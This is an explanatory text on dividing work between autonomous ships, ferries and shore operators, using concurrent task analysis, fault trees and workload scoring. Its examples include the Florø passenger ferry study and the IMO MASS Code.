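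At level 1, choosing the manoeuvre and applying Rule 15 move into the operator's tree. Each new course or speed order adds a command that the operator sends and the ship must receive. If the software does not detect other vessels, detection moves ashore too. The ship's routine transmission of sensor data, a supporting task at level 2, then becomes essential to the operator throughout the encounter.

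At level 4, full autonomy, the ship informs a person only in an emergency. In a crossing that goes well, the operator has no tasks to link to the ship's. In an emergency, the operator must notice the ship's message and respond to it, probably without having followed the events that led up to it. In Pikouni's fault tree analysis, a fully autonomous ship was more likely to have a higher failure rate than one that a shore control centre could supervise or steer. The comparison is tentative because there was little accurate data on such new ships and Pikouni had to estimate many of the risks. Pikouni plausibly attributes the difference to the control centre acting as a backup, even though it also makes human error possible.

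Putting a person back on board changes the analysis even if the software stays the same. Liu and Che consider a remotely controlled ship with an officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation on the bridge. Both the officer and the operator ashore have the right to intervene, and the officer has to take control if the radio link fails or the operator does not avoid the collision. A CoTA of this ship needs a third tree for the officer's tasks, with the loss of the link as a trigger. The officer and the operator also need interface tasks to settle which of them has control. Without these tasks, each could leave the manoeuvre to the other, or both could send orders to the ship at once.

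### When the level changes during the encounter

The division of work can also change as the two vessels approach each other. Liu and Che describe these changes as shifts between three levels of human control. At the low level, the operator monitors the ship and watches for alerts. At the intermediate level, the operator collects information and assesses a proposal. At the high level, the operator steers. An alert with a proposal moves the operator from low to intermediate, while a warning that the ship has found no solution moves the operator straight from low to high.

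The level of human control can rise from intermediate to high for two reasons. Either the software proposed a bad manoeuvre and the operator spotted the problem, or the manoeuvre was good and the operator misjudged it. In the second case, the operator takes over a ship that was about to avoid the collision by itself. Both cases follow the same path through the event sequence diagram, from event 4 to event 6, and involve the same tasks. If the proposal is bad and the operator accepts it, the level of human control doesn't rise, and nothing in the sequence of tasks indicates a problem.

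A takeover also leaves less time for the remaining tasks. Suppose two ships are crossing at right angles, each at 12 knots, and are 6 nautical miles apart when the alert sounds. They are approaching each other at

√(12² + 12²) ≈ 17 knots,

so they will meet in about 21 minutes. If the operator takes 3 minutes to notice the alert and 5 minutes to assess and reject the proposal, 13 minutes remain and the ships are about 3.7 miles apart. In that time the operator has to plan a path and send it, and the ship has to turn. These figures are invented, but an analyst could make the same calculation for a real ship by adding durations to the tasks on each path. The sudden increase in the operator's workload matters too, since planning a path takes more effort than checking one.

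Delay can cause trouble even if the operator accepts the ship's proposal. The ship worked it out for vessels 6 miles apart, and a turn that would have been ample then may be too small 8 minutes later. The ship therefore needs a further task of updating the proposal while it waits and sending the new version ashore. The operator then has to notice that the proposal has changed.

A takeover at level 3 has a different complication, because the ship may already be turning when the operator intervenes. The operator needs to know what manoeuvre the ship has started, and the ship needs to stop it before following new commands. An analyst would add an interface task for each of these. The other vessel's crew may also have seen the first turn and begun to respond. Once the danger has passed, the operator has to hand control back, and the ship has to confirm that it has resumed steering.

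In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe looks for ways to help an operator monitoring several ships quickly understand unexpected situations. One suggestion is to run a copy of the ship's decision-making software in the control centre, in parallel with the original and with the same updates. In the crossing encounter, this could let the operator see how the software interprets the situation before deciding whether to take over. In a CoTA, keeping the two copies synchronised would be a parallel task with an interface at each end. The copy would still depend on data from the ship, so if the radar misplaced the other vessel, both copies would probably make the same mistake.

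## Dividing work between ferry, supervisor and control centre

The ferry study by Thieme and colleagues shows how far CoTA can help with function allocation. It is part of AutoSafe, a Norwegian research project on the safety of automated passenger ferries, and looks at a ferry planned for the coastal town of Florø.

### The ferry and the people behind it

The ferry would carry up to 25 passengers between the town centre and an offshore supply base. The 2.6-kilometre crossing takes 15 to 20 minutes at 5 or 6 knots. The 11-metre boat runs on batteries and charges at both quays. In normal operation it has no crew on board.

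A safety supervisor and an operator support the ferry from the shore control centre. The supervisor has a boat and can reach the ferry within minutes, while the operator stays at the centre throughout. Passengers can call them with an emergency button. The functions are divided as follows.

| Agent | Functions |
|---|---|
| Autonomous system | Transit and docking; lookout and navigation; safe boarding and disembarking; counting and monitoring passengers |
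| Safety supervisor | Monitoring the system and answering calls and alarms; inspecting the ferry in an emergency and requesting help; manual control and operational decisions when needed; looking after passengers in an emergency |
| Operator | Supporting passengers and the supervisor on demand; calling and coordinating the emergency services; managing the fleet; monitoring the ferry's condition and maintenance |

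This division leaves some questions open. For example, the supervisor requests emergency help and the operator calls for it, but the table does not show how the request reaches the operator, or whether the operator may call an ambulance without a request.

Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that using two people for one small ferry is not commercially attractive. They expect the same arrangement to support several ferries later, with one control centre serving routes in different places. How many ships one person can supervise depends on workload. A supervisor who has to arrive within minutes cannot cover a route in another town, so expansion would probably put supervisors and operators in different buildings. They would then need a radio or telephone link to discuss anything they now settle in person.

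### Checking the plan against the rules

The Norwegian Maritime Authority requires a gap analysis for ships that will sail partly or fully uncrewed. The applicant compares the planned design with the existing rules and lists every deviation. For each deviation, a risk assessment must show that the new solution is as safe as the one in the rules, and a third party must verify the new solution.

The method used by Thieme and colleagues has four steps: identifying gaps between the design and the regulations, describing a scenario, carrying out the concurrent task analysis, and writing the procedure. The gaps come first because they show where the ferry and the people supporting it need a procedure. To find them, Thieme and colleagues examined five Norwegian regulations paragraph by paragraph. Where a paragraph applies and the design does not meet it, the options are to change the design or operation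 to comply, use an alternative solution, compensate with other measures such as greater robustness, or apply for an exemption.

| Regulation | Result for the ferry |
|---|---|
| Safety in passenger spaces | The ferry can meet the requirements. A portable joystick lets the supervisor steer from wherever the view is good. |
| Manning | The three agents together cover all the required functions, but they need procedures for watchkeeping, emergencies and first aid. |
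| Watchkeeping | Does not apply, because of the ferry's size and the waters it sails in. |
| Operating arrangements | The rules assume an engine room with people in it, which the ferry does not have. The control system must also allow a switch to manual control under any conditions. |
| Life-saving appliances | The ferry has no rescue boat, survival craft or marine evacuation system. Flares and a VHF radio are with the supervisor instead of on board. |

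The engine-room gap comes mainly from outdated wording. The ferry's batteries power its thrusters directly, so there is no engine to tend during a crossing.

The gap in life-saving equipment is the most serious. The designers argue that the equipment can be left out because the ferry should not sink or tilt far. Its hull has separate compartments and flotation foam, its power and propulsion systems have physically separate backups, and it sails in sheltered water close to shore. The supervisor would steer or tow the ferry to land instead of evacuating passengers into a raft. Thieme and colleagues argue that the usual equipment would make such a small ferry needlessly complex, and that regulators should amend the rules to allow for cases like this.

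This solution replaces equipment that would be available at once with a person who has to travel. At an assumed speed of 20 knots, the supervisor's boat would take a little over four minutes to cover the full route. The supervisor also has to get from the control centre to the boat and from the boat onto the ferry. The plan still needs an agreed response time, and the ferry can sail only in weather that the supervisor's boat can also handle.

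### Four minimum risk conditions

The ferry must be able to keep its passengers reasonably safe by itself for a while because the supervisor has to travel to it. The design includes four minimum risk conditions, which are states the ferry enters for this purpose when it cannot continue normally.

| Condition | Typical reasons | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the quay | Bad weather, a control system problem, low battery | The ferry does not depart |
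| Go to the closest quay | A propulsion fault, partial loss of power, a medical emergency | Passengers leave at the quay |
| Stop and hold position | A fault in the navigation system, or the ferry has left its permitted area | The supervisor steers or tows it to a quay |
| Drop the emergency anchor | Loss of power, or the supervisor's decision | The supervisor tows it to the closest shore |

In a critical situation, the supervisor's first choice is to go to the closest quay, because this requires no rescue at sea. If the power fails, the anchor drops automatically to stop the ferry from drifting.

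All four may be unattainable if the ferry is burning or sinking. Fire is the hardest case for this design, because passengers on a ferry that has stopped mid-crossing have no survival craft and must wait for the supervisor. The ferry can start fighting the fire automatically, but the passengers' safety then depends on the extinguishing system and on how long the journey takes.

For the second step, the scenario, Thieme and colleagues chose emergencies in which the ferry has stopped on the water, either holding its position or at anchor. The cause may be a failure of the autonomous system, a fire, or flooding after a collision or grounding. The scenario is drawn as a flowchart for the three agents, with dashed arrows where they exchange information.

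### From task trees to a six-step procedure

The third step was the CoTA, with one tree for each agent. In the ferry's tree, for example, choosing a minimum risk condition includes assessing the ferry's state, making the choice and informing the supervisor. The operator's tree covers finding out which emergency services the ferry needs, requesting them and following their work. The supervisor and the operator also have communication tasks, such as acknowledging each other's messages.

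The fourth step turned the trees into a procedure with one column for each agent, which shows what all three are doing at the same time.

| Step | Ferry | Safety supervisor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects the problem | | |
| 2 | Sends the alarm, goes to a minimum risk condition, fights any fire | Responds to the alarm and assesses the ferry's condition | Responds to the alarm and assesses the ferry's condition |
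| 3 | Holds position or anchors, and sends data on request | Travels to the ferry | Checks that the minimum risk condition is suitable, briefs the supervisor, talks to passengers, calls emergency services if needed |
| 4 | Sends data on request | Inspects the ferry, checks the minimum risk condition again, helps passengers, tells the operator what help is needed | Monitors the ferry, talks to passengers, briefs the supervisor, coordinates emergency services |
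| 5 | Follows the supervisor's commands | Steers the ferry to shore, or tows it if it is at anchor | Continues as in step 4 |
| 6 | | Helps passengers off | Coordinates emergency services and briefs the supervisor |

In step 3 of the procedure, the operator judges whether the ferry needs an ambulance and, if so, calls one without waiting for a request. From step 4, the supervisor can see the injured and reports what the injured need, and the operator passes this on.

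Two more columns list the decision criteria and the information needs. In step 2 the ferry chooses its minimum risk condition according to its power supply, its ability to navigate and hold position, and the extent of any fire, damage or flooding. In step 3 the operator judges the same things from sensor data, and in step 4 the supervisor judges them by looking. Unlike the list of functions, these columns show that three agents each decide, within a few minutes, whether the ferry is safe where it is.

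The procedure has no step for settling a disagreement between the operator and the supervisor. For example, the operator might conclude from the sensors that the ferry can stay at anchor, while the supervisor sees water rising in the passenger room. The supervisor is responsible for any operational decisions, so the supervisor's view presumably prevails, but a written procedure should make this explicit.

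The criteria also list what to consider without giving limits. For example, they include "status of water ingress" but not how much water makes a minimum risk condition unsafe. Someone has to set that limit before the software can use it, and preferably before a person has to decide under pressure.

The information needs come closer to a specification, because each one implies a piece of equipment. All three agents need to know the type, severity and location of any damage. The operator needs two-way video and voice contact with the passengers, and both human agents need to know who is hurt. Thieme and colleagues' examples of equipment include a fire detection system that can locate a fire and gauge its severity, and sensors that show where the hull is damaged and how high the water has risen. They identified the criteria and information needs from the CoTA with help from the project's partners,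 so the lists depend partly on expert judgement.

During step 3 the supervisor is driving a boat and cannot safely study a screen, so a spoken briefing from the operator may work better than the same data on a display. The trees do not specify how to deliver the information, so a designer still has to decide.

The analysis does not treat passengers as an agent or give them a tree, although the procedure depends on them. They may be the first to notice smoke, and until the supervisor arrives only they can stop someone's bleeding. An analyst who gave them a tree would have to ask what they need to hear from the operator and whether they could act on it.

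### Does the analysis divide the work?

In the Florø study, the operating concept set the main division of work before the CoTA began. The ferry would navigate, a supervisor would come by boat and an operator would coordinate. The gap analysis then made the supervisor responsible for what a rescue boat and a survival craft would normally provide. Thieme and colleagues also cite earlier work by Holte and colleagues, who assigned functions on automated passenger vessels to automation, people on board or people ashore for scenarios such as fire, evacuation and man overboard.

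Every CoTA follows this order. It starts with the choice of agents, because the analyst needs at least a provisional division of work to build the trees.

The analyst arguably allocates some work during the analysis, because re-description produces smaller tasks that nobody has assigned yet. For example, the operating concept makes the operator responsible for on-demand passenger support and the supervisor responsible for passengers in an emergency. The analyst then divides the task of talking to passengers over time. In the procedure, the operator talks to them while the supervisor is travelling, and the supervisor joins in on arrival.

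CoTA does not determine which agent would do a task better. The operator talks to passengers during step 3 because the supervisor is busy driving, a common-sense choice that the analyst makes by comparing two columns. CoTA makes that kind of reasoning much easier, but an analyst can use it to describe a poor division of work as easily as a good one. It helps test a proposed division by showing what each agent must know, what it must send and when responsibility changes hands.

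### Comparing two divisions

A designer could use CoTA to compare allocations by drawing the trees for each one. The scenario, Task 0 and the stop rules stay the same, so any difference between the trees comes from the division of work. The designer moves a task from one agent to another, works out what information the new agent needs for it, and compares the two lists of interface and trigger tasks.

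The gap analysis for the Florø ferry concluded that remote control from the shore control centre has to be possible under foreseeable conditions, but in the emergency procedure only the supervisor steers. If the navigation software fails in mid-crossing while the thrusters and the radio link still work, the ferry stops and holds its position, and either the supervisor or an operator in the control centre could bring it in.

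| | Supervisor steers | Operator steers |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry can move | Once the supervisor has arrived | Once the operator has taken control |
| Information for steering | The supervisor's own view, plus the ferry's status on a portable screen | Live video and sensor data from the ferry |
| Link that must work | Joystick to ferry | Radio link between ferry and control centre, in both directions |
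| Inspection before moving | The supervisor looks at the ferry | Sensors and cameras only |
| Talking to passengers on the way in | Supervisor or operator | Operator, who is also steering |

The left column follows the study, and the right column is a hypothetical alternative. Letting the operator steer avoids the wait for the boat, but it makes the rescue depend on the cameras and the radio link, and it gives the operator two demanding tasks at once. Another option is that the operator could start steering immediately, and the supervisor could come alongside to look after the passengers. This would need new interface tasks, since the operator would have to slow or stop the ferry for the supervisor to board, and the supervisor would have to confirm that they were safely on deck.

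To choose between these arrangements, the designer needs estimates of time, workload and probability of failure as well as a count of interface tasks. A division with fewer links may still be worse if one of them is a radio connection that often fails.

Thieme and colleagues drew trees for only one division of work. The second collision case by Ramos and colleagues comes closer to comparing divisions, because it covers different ship designs and levels of autonomy.

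### Whether the arrangement is safe enough

Even if an arrangement covers every required function, CoTA alone cannot show that it is safe. Thieme and colleagues write that further analysis and documentation must show whether their arrangement is as safe as conventional crewing. The missing rescue boat also needs its own risk assessment.

The evidence may be hard to obtain by any method. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) discusses the principle that an alternative design must be at least as safe as a conventional one. Human behaviour is difficult to measure, so there is no clear baseline for the comparison, and automation can bring risks that traditional analyses do not cover. For the Florø ferry, an assessor would need to know how well the crew of an ordinary small ferry handles a fire, and compare that with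 an operator giving instructions over a loudspeaker before a boat arrives.

The study's gap analysis covered only five of the more than ten regulations that could apply to the ferry. It left out terrorism, sabotage and vandalism, and the CoTA covered only the tasks that seemed most important for risk.

The six-step procedure does not deal with a person in the water, although a related study of two planned ferries identified man overboard as a concern. *Hazards and Risks of Automated Passenger Ferry Operations in Norway* covers one ferry that closely resembles the Florø boat, with a maximum of 25 people and a route of about 2.5 kilometres, and another that would take up to 130 people 16 kilometres across a fjord. Working with manufacturers, operators and the maritime authorities, the researchers also identified fire, collision or grounding, evacuation and sensor failure as areas of concern.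 If someone fell overboard, the ferry would have to detect the fall and perhaps stay near the person without running its thrusters too close, while the supervisor would have to find them. These tasks need their own scenario and trees.

In 2023 the ferry was still in early design. Thieme and colleagues planned to continue analysing design requirements and risk, and to explore a method for reviewing control rooms in selected critical scenarios.

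### What the MASS Code asks of masters and operators

International rules for dividing work between ship and shore are newer than the Florø study. IMO adopted its voluntary MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several national delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's committee report.

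The code applies to cargo ships, so it does not govern the Florø ferry. It is still a useful comparison because its approval process builds on the same IMO guidelines for alternative designs that Norway uses for uncrewed ships. It also calls for two documents that resemble the products of the ferry study: a regulatory gap analysis and a task allocation summary, which describes how people and machines share the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.

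CoTA fits the second document well. IMO defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, and a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. These steps nearly match the phases of the IDA model, but they divide the middle of the process differently. A set of CoTA trees therefore already contains much of what the summary needs. The summary should also allow readers to evaluate the operators' expected workload, and a list of tasks is only a starting point for that.

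Any allocation under the Code must include a master. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and a new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over. The master may be ashore if the ship is empty of people, but should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". If this provision were extended unchanged to passenger ships, it would rule out the Florø concept, in which a boat carries 25 passengers with nobody in charge on board. A mandatory code for passenger ferries would have to relax the provision, or the ferry would need a crew member.

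The Code also requires that two locations never have control of a ship at the same time, and that both the ship and the control centre show which location has control. In the six-step procedure, the supervisor simply starts steering in step 5. An analyst following the Code would add tasks to the ferry's trees for requesting control, granting it and displaying the change to the operator.

For remote operators, the main requirements are as follows:

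- They need qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation.
- They must have ample time and sufficient information to understand the situation and take over.
- They must be able to override autonomous navigation immediately, by simple means that do not depend on the system they are overriding.
- A centre that operates several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and a plan for sharing out the watches.

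Adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. The Florø planners would face this situation, though under Norwegian rules, if they expanded to more ferries.

IMO's safety committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. It also postponed a proposal on human-automation interaction to an experience-building phase, in which countries will try out the voluntary Code.

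In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the lawyer Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a master may be responsible for a ship without having the information, time, authority or means to act. An analyst could use CoTA to look for part of this gap. If the master has to decide whether to override the software, the trees should contain one task that delivers the necessary information and another that carries the command back to the ship. If either task is missing, the master would be responsible for the decision but lack the information to make it or the means to carry it out.

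Finding out whether the master has enough time requires a trial or at least a timed simulation. Da Luz proposes using the experience-building phase to test overrides under time pressure, transfers of command between control centres, and software updates that change which tasks the ship performs. The task trees would also need redrawing after such an update. IMO planned to begin work on the framework for this phase in December 2026.

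## How one agent's failure spreads to another

Ramos and colleagues added fault trees to H-SIA in *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–System interaction in autonomy* because they considered it necessary to know the paths to failure in order to analyse risk and find ways to reduce it.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause until reaching failures that need no further explanation, called basic events. Any event between these and the top event is an intermediate event. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes event trees, which run forwards, as the complement to fault trees. H-SIA combines fault trees with an event sequence diagram, which also runs forwards.

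Gates connect each event to its causes. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a textbook chapter on system safety, describes the two basic ones:

- **AND gate:** the event happens only if all of its inputs happen.
- **OR gate:** any one input, or any combination of them, is enough.

Suppose a ship loses its steering if the rudder jams, or if the main and backup power supplies both fail. The fault tree has an OR gate at the top, with "the rudder jams" as one input and an AND gate for the two power supplies as the other.

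A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The steering example has two minimal cut sets, {rudder jams} and {main supply fails, backup supply fails}. A jammed rudder together with a failed main supply is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the jammed rudder is enough on its own. Designers usually look first at minimal cut sets with only one event, since nothing else has to go wrong.

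The tree can also give a probability. If two inputs are independent and have probabilities a and b, the probability of the output is a × b for an AND gate and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for an OR gate.

### From tasks to basic failures

Most of a fault tree's contents already exist when an analyst using H-SIA draws it. An example is the event "the operator learns that another vessel is on a collision course".

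| Source | Place in the fault tree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the sequence diagram that fails | Top event | The operator does not learn of the other vessel |
| A CoTA task that fails | Intermediate event | The ship does not raise the alarm |
| A failure in one IDA phase | Basic event | The ship's sensors do not register the vessel (I); the software judges that there is no danger (D); the ship does not transmit the alarm (A); the operator overlooks the alarm (I) |

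*Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling* takes this approach with a simplified model of a real cargo ship that delivers fish feed along the Norwegian coast. The thesis uses CoTA tasks as the intermediate events, then divides the ship's and the operators' failures by IDA phase.

All the gates in the alarm example are OR gates because the operator learns of the vessel only if every task succeeds. Each of the four basic events is therefore a minimal cut set, meaning it can cause the failure on its own. An AND gate appears only if the design includes another way to succeed, such as a second, independent alarm.

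Three of the four failures are the ship's, although the top event is about the operator. The tree crosses from one agent to the other at the alarm, which is an interface task in the CoTA. Whenever a task takes input from another agent, the analyst should continue the tree into that agent's tasks. Otherwise, the analyst might stop at "operator overlooks the alarm" and record only a human error.

A task can fail in several ways, so an analyst has to decide how to define its failure. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, converted seven basic tasks of a ferry operator into errors. "Press the button for takeover control" became a failure to press it in time, and "assess collision risks" became a failure to assess them correctly and in time. A late assessment and a wrong one need different remedies, so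 an analyst may want to treat them as separate basic events.

### One set of trees for different ships

Ramos and colleagues claim three novelties for their fault trees compared with common ones.

**The trees model the system as a whole.** A single tree can contain a sensor fault, a software misjudgement and an operator's mistake.

**The trees are generic.** They can accommodate a variety of system designs, so an analyst does not have to start again for every ship.

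The trees in H-SIA lead to basic failure events, as ordinary fault trees do, so this feature is hard to see as new by itself. It makes more sense given that the basic failures apply to different autonomous concepts. An analyst can start from an existing list and compare two designs failure by failure.

A general list has to leave out details specific to one design. For example, the supervisor of the Florø ferry would steer it with a portable joystick, which might have a flat battery. A generic tree could include "the command does not reach the ship", but someone who knows the ferry would still have to add the flat battery as a cause.

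The collision case study by Ramos and colleagues illustrates how the extended method can identify failure events and support a risk assessment. These events include failures that arise in the interaction between ship and operators, and failures that start with one agent and pass to the other. Because the case study is a demonstration, it is better evidence that the trees are usable than that they are complete.

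EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, has also used a fault tree for collisions, with the top event "MASS fails in collision avoidance". It proposed risk controls for the reliability of navigation systems and of operators' responses when those systems fail. H-SIA instead uses a sequence diagram to model the overall course of the encounter and fault trees to model why particular events in it fail.

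### An operator failure that starts in the workshop

An apparent operator error can have much earlier causes, as a tree for driverless taxis shows. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) studied cars with no safety driver, along with a remote operations centre and a maintenance centre. If a car meets a situation it cannot handle, it should fall back to a safer state, such as a controlled stop. If it does not, a remote operator acts as the second barrier and should command it to do so.

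The top event in the example is that the operator fails to detect and plan the necessary fallback. In one branch, the communication link between car and operator fails, and the car's self-diagnosis does not detect this. In the other, the link works but the operator does not act correctly on the information, either through a mistake or because the car has sent wrong or incomplete data.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues list seven failures at the bottom of the tree. Only two are operator errors: misjudging the car's state and not following the fallback procedure. The other five are a failed self-diagnosis, faulty communication equipment, lost network coverage, uninformative status data and a faulty perception system.

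Some of these failures may start in the maintenance centre. If a maintenance crew skips a software update, the car may stop sending some of the data the operator needs to judge its condition. The operator then sees nothing wrong and sends no command. An investigator who looked only at the control room might conclude that the operator had been inattentive and recommend training, which would not fix the problem.

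A ship has the same kind of dependency, but on shipyards and service engineers instead of the workshop. They appear in the fault tree only if the analyst includes them as agents or traces equipment failures back to their work.

### When two barriers are really one

Dependence between agents can greatly change a calculated risk. Suppose an autonomous ship steers around any target it detects and also sounds an alarm ashore. For illustration, let the ship miss a target with probability 0.01 and the operator miss an alarm with probability 0.05.

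An analyst who treats ship and operator as independent barriers multiplies the two numbers. The probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or once in 2,000 encounters. But the alarm comes from the ship. If the ship misses the target, there is no alarm for the operator to notice. An operator who relies wholly on the alarm will then miss the target every time, so the probability is 0.01, or once in 100 encounters. This is twenty times higher.

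The fault tree gives the same answer if the analyst includes the link. Let S mean that the ship misses the target and A that the operator misses an alarm. The operator is unaware of the target if there is no alarm or if the operator misses it, so the top event is

S AND (S OR A).

The whole expression is true exactly when S is true, so it reduces to S, and the only minimal cut set is {S}. The result does not depend on the operator's 0.05, so training the operator to catch every alarm would not prevent any of these failures.

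The analyst has to reduce the expression before putting in the probabilities, because both appearances of S are the same missed target. Working upwards gate by gate treats them as separate events and gives the wrong number, even if the tree is drawn correctly. In that calculation, the probability of S OR A is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595, and multiplying by 0.01 gives about 0.0006.

The operator may sometimes spot a target on the screen without an alarm. If this happens with probability u, the probability that both agents miss the target is 0.01 × (1 − u).

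| Targets the operator notices unaided | Probability that both miss | Compared with 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 20 times higher |
| 30% | 0.007 | 14 times higher |
| 60% | 0.004 | 8 times higher |
| 95% | 0.0005 | The same |

The last row shows that treating the barriers as independent, as the original calculation did, means assuming that the operator is as good at finding a target nobody has pointed out as at noticing an alarm. That is unlikely for someone watching six ships.

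The value of u also depends on the time available. In simulator trials by Cheng and colleagues, operators always took over in time when they had 60 seconds, even without a warning, but never did when they had 20 seconds, no warning and three ferries to watch. Each condition had only a few trials.

The reason for the ship's miss matters too. Suppose half of the missed targets never appear in the sensor data, while in the other half the data are good but the software misjudges them. The operator cannot see the first kind on the screen and spots 60% of the second. The probability that both miss is then

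0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.007.

This is the same result as for an operator who notices 30% of all missed targets, but dividing the ship's failures into I and D shows more clearly what to fix. Better displays could help only with the software's misjudgements. For the sensor failures, the operator needs information from elsewhere, such as a separate radar or a call from the other vessel.

### The same failures at another level of autonomy

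The numbers above are for a ship that turns without waiting for the operator's approval. If the ship has to wait, as in the crossing encounter, a missed alarm is dangerous even when the ship has detected the target. For an operator who relies entirely on the alarm, the top event "the operator does not respond to the target" becomes S OR A, with a probability of 0.0595.

The basic events have not changed, but there are now two minimal cut sets, {S} and {A}, and the missed alarm is the larger contributor. Training the operator to notice alarms, which was useless on the first ship, would be one of the most effective measures on this one. This is an example of how the same generic basic failures can be used for several designs if the analyst changes the logic connecting them. The calculation leaves out bad manoeuvres, which the operator of the waiting ship has a chance to reject.

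The same mistake about independence can occur between trees. A faulty radar might appear in the tree for "the ship fails to detect the target" and again, later in the encounter, in the tree for "the operator fails to plan a safe path". If the analyst calculates each tree separately and multiplies the results along a path through the sequence diagram, the single fault is treated as two independent failures. The analyst therefore has to combine the trees on a path before calculating the result.

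### Timing, recovery and changes of control

Standard fault trees are static: they show which failures occur but not when. Selvaraj and colleagues, who study the safety of autonomous driving, consider them unsuitable for events that depend on time, order or the state of the system. Correa-Jullian and colleagues make a similar criticism of both fault trees and event sequence diagrams, but still find both useful for identifying hazards. Their own diagram allows only one event to interrupt each trip, although they acknowledge that several could happen at once.

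**Timing.** An analyst can include a time limit in a basic event, such as "does not assess the situation within 5 minutes", but separate limits can give the wrong result when the tasks share one deadline. Suppose the operator has 20 minutes for four tasks and the analyst allows 5 minutes for each. An operator who takes 7 minutes over the first task and 2 over each of the others finishes with 7 minutes to spare, but counts as having failed. If the analyst allows 6 minutes for each task instead, an operator who takes 5½ minutes over each one meets every limit but finishes 2 minutes too late.

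An AND gate gives the same result whichever input happens first, but the order can affect the outcome. If the ship's radio fails after the operator has sent a good command, the ship may still avoid the collision, but if it fails a minute earlier, the command never arrives. The sequence diagram preserves the order of its events, so an analyst can handle some of these cases by adding an event to it. Engineers have also developed dynamic fault trees, which can represent spare components, different operating modes and failures that depend on one another.

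**Recovery.** An operator who enters a wrong waypoint may notice the ship turning the wrong way and correct the waypoint. The analyst can model this by putting "enters a wrong waypoint" and "does not correct it" under an AND gate, but these events are rarely independent. A typing error is easy to recognise, whereas an operator who has misunderstood where the other vessel is going will probably think the ship's wrong turn is right. If the recovery involves several further tasks, it fits better as a new branch in the sequence diagram, with its own tasks and fault tree.

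A fault tree applies to one particular division of work. For a planned change of control, such as taking remote control near port, the analyst can draw one tree for each stage of the voyage. A change during an encounter is harder to model because a failure inside the tree may cause it. If the operator wrongly rejects a good manoeuvre, the operator then has to steer the ship, which adds new tasks and possible errors. The extra work can also make those errors more likely, so their probabilities depend on what has already happened. Liu and Che argue that current fault tree methods cannot describe this, and add a new kind of gate for high workload.

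## Operator workload and human error

An analyst who gives each operator error one fixed probability misses the effect of the extra work that a takeover brings. To include that effect, the analyst has to estimate the operator's workload at each stage of the encounter and how much more often people make errors as workload increases.

### What the task trees show

A CoTA gives information about operator workload even before anyone adds numbers. Its plans mark the tasks that an operator performs at the same time. In the crossing encounter, the operator keeps monitoring all six ships while doing everything else, so an alert adds to the existing work. The trigger tasks show which tasks arrive together. A single alarm requires the operator to identify the ship, collect data on two vessels, and read and judge a proposal. The interface tasks show where the ship or the operator has to wait for the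 other. A ship that needs approval cannot turn until the operator answers, so a heavy load on the operator also delays the ship.

Waiting for the operator matters most when two ships raise alarms at once. A CoTA normally covers one encounter, so the analyst has to draw the same operator's tasks twice to see the conflict. The trees then show that both ships are waiting for the same person, but they don't show how long each ship waits.

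The analyst can add up task durations to check whether one operator has time to handle several alarms. In the earlier invented timings, the vessels meet 21 minutes after the alert, and the operator takes 3 minutes to notice it and 5 to assess the proposal. If two ships raise alarms together and the operator assesses them in turn, the second assessment ends after 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 minutes, with 8 minutes left. With three alarms, the last ship has only 3 minutes left because its proposal has to wait for the other two, even though each assessment still takes 5 minutes.

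Durations still do not show how demanding a task is. "Read the proposal" and "plan a safe path" each take one line in the tree, although planning needs far more concentration. The tree also leaves out the operator's capacity, which depends on training, fatigue and equipment. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* (2024) identifies poor coordination between people and computers at the decision stage as a pivotal factor. The same tasks could therefore overload an operator at one console but not at another.

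### Scoring the demand

Liu and Che add demand ratings and a limit on capacity. They take the operator's tasks from Ramos and colleagues and sort them into the three levels of human control described earlier: monitoring (low), assessing a proposal (intermediate) and steering (high).

Analysts score each task with VACP, a method named after the visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demands it covers. McCracken and Aldrich developed it in 1984 for helicopter crews. It has a fixed list of activities, each rated from 0 to 7. On the visual scale, noticing that an image has appeared scores 1, reading scores 5.1 and continuous scanning scores 6. On the cognitive scale, a simple association scores 1 and a calculation scores 7. Later users split psychomotor demand into fine movement, gross movement, speech and touch. In this version, pressing a button scores 2.2 and typing a series of entries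 scores 7.

The analyst matches each task to the closest activity on the list and adds up the ratings. Liu and Che's sum for the intermediate level follows.

| What the operator does | Scale | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the data on both vessels and the proposal | Visual | 5.1 |
| Takes in the proposed manoeuvre | Cognitive | 5.3 |
| Judges the situation and decides what to do | Cognitive | 6.8 |
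| Listens to colleagues or the vessel traffic service | Auditory | 6.0 |
| Speaks to them | Speech | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | **27.2** |

The low level scores 20.6 and the high level 41.6. Liu and Che assume that performance starts to decline above 25, so an operator who only monitors stays within the limit, while one who assesses a proposal or steers exceeds it.

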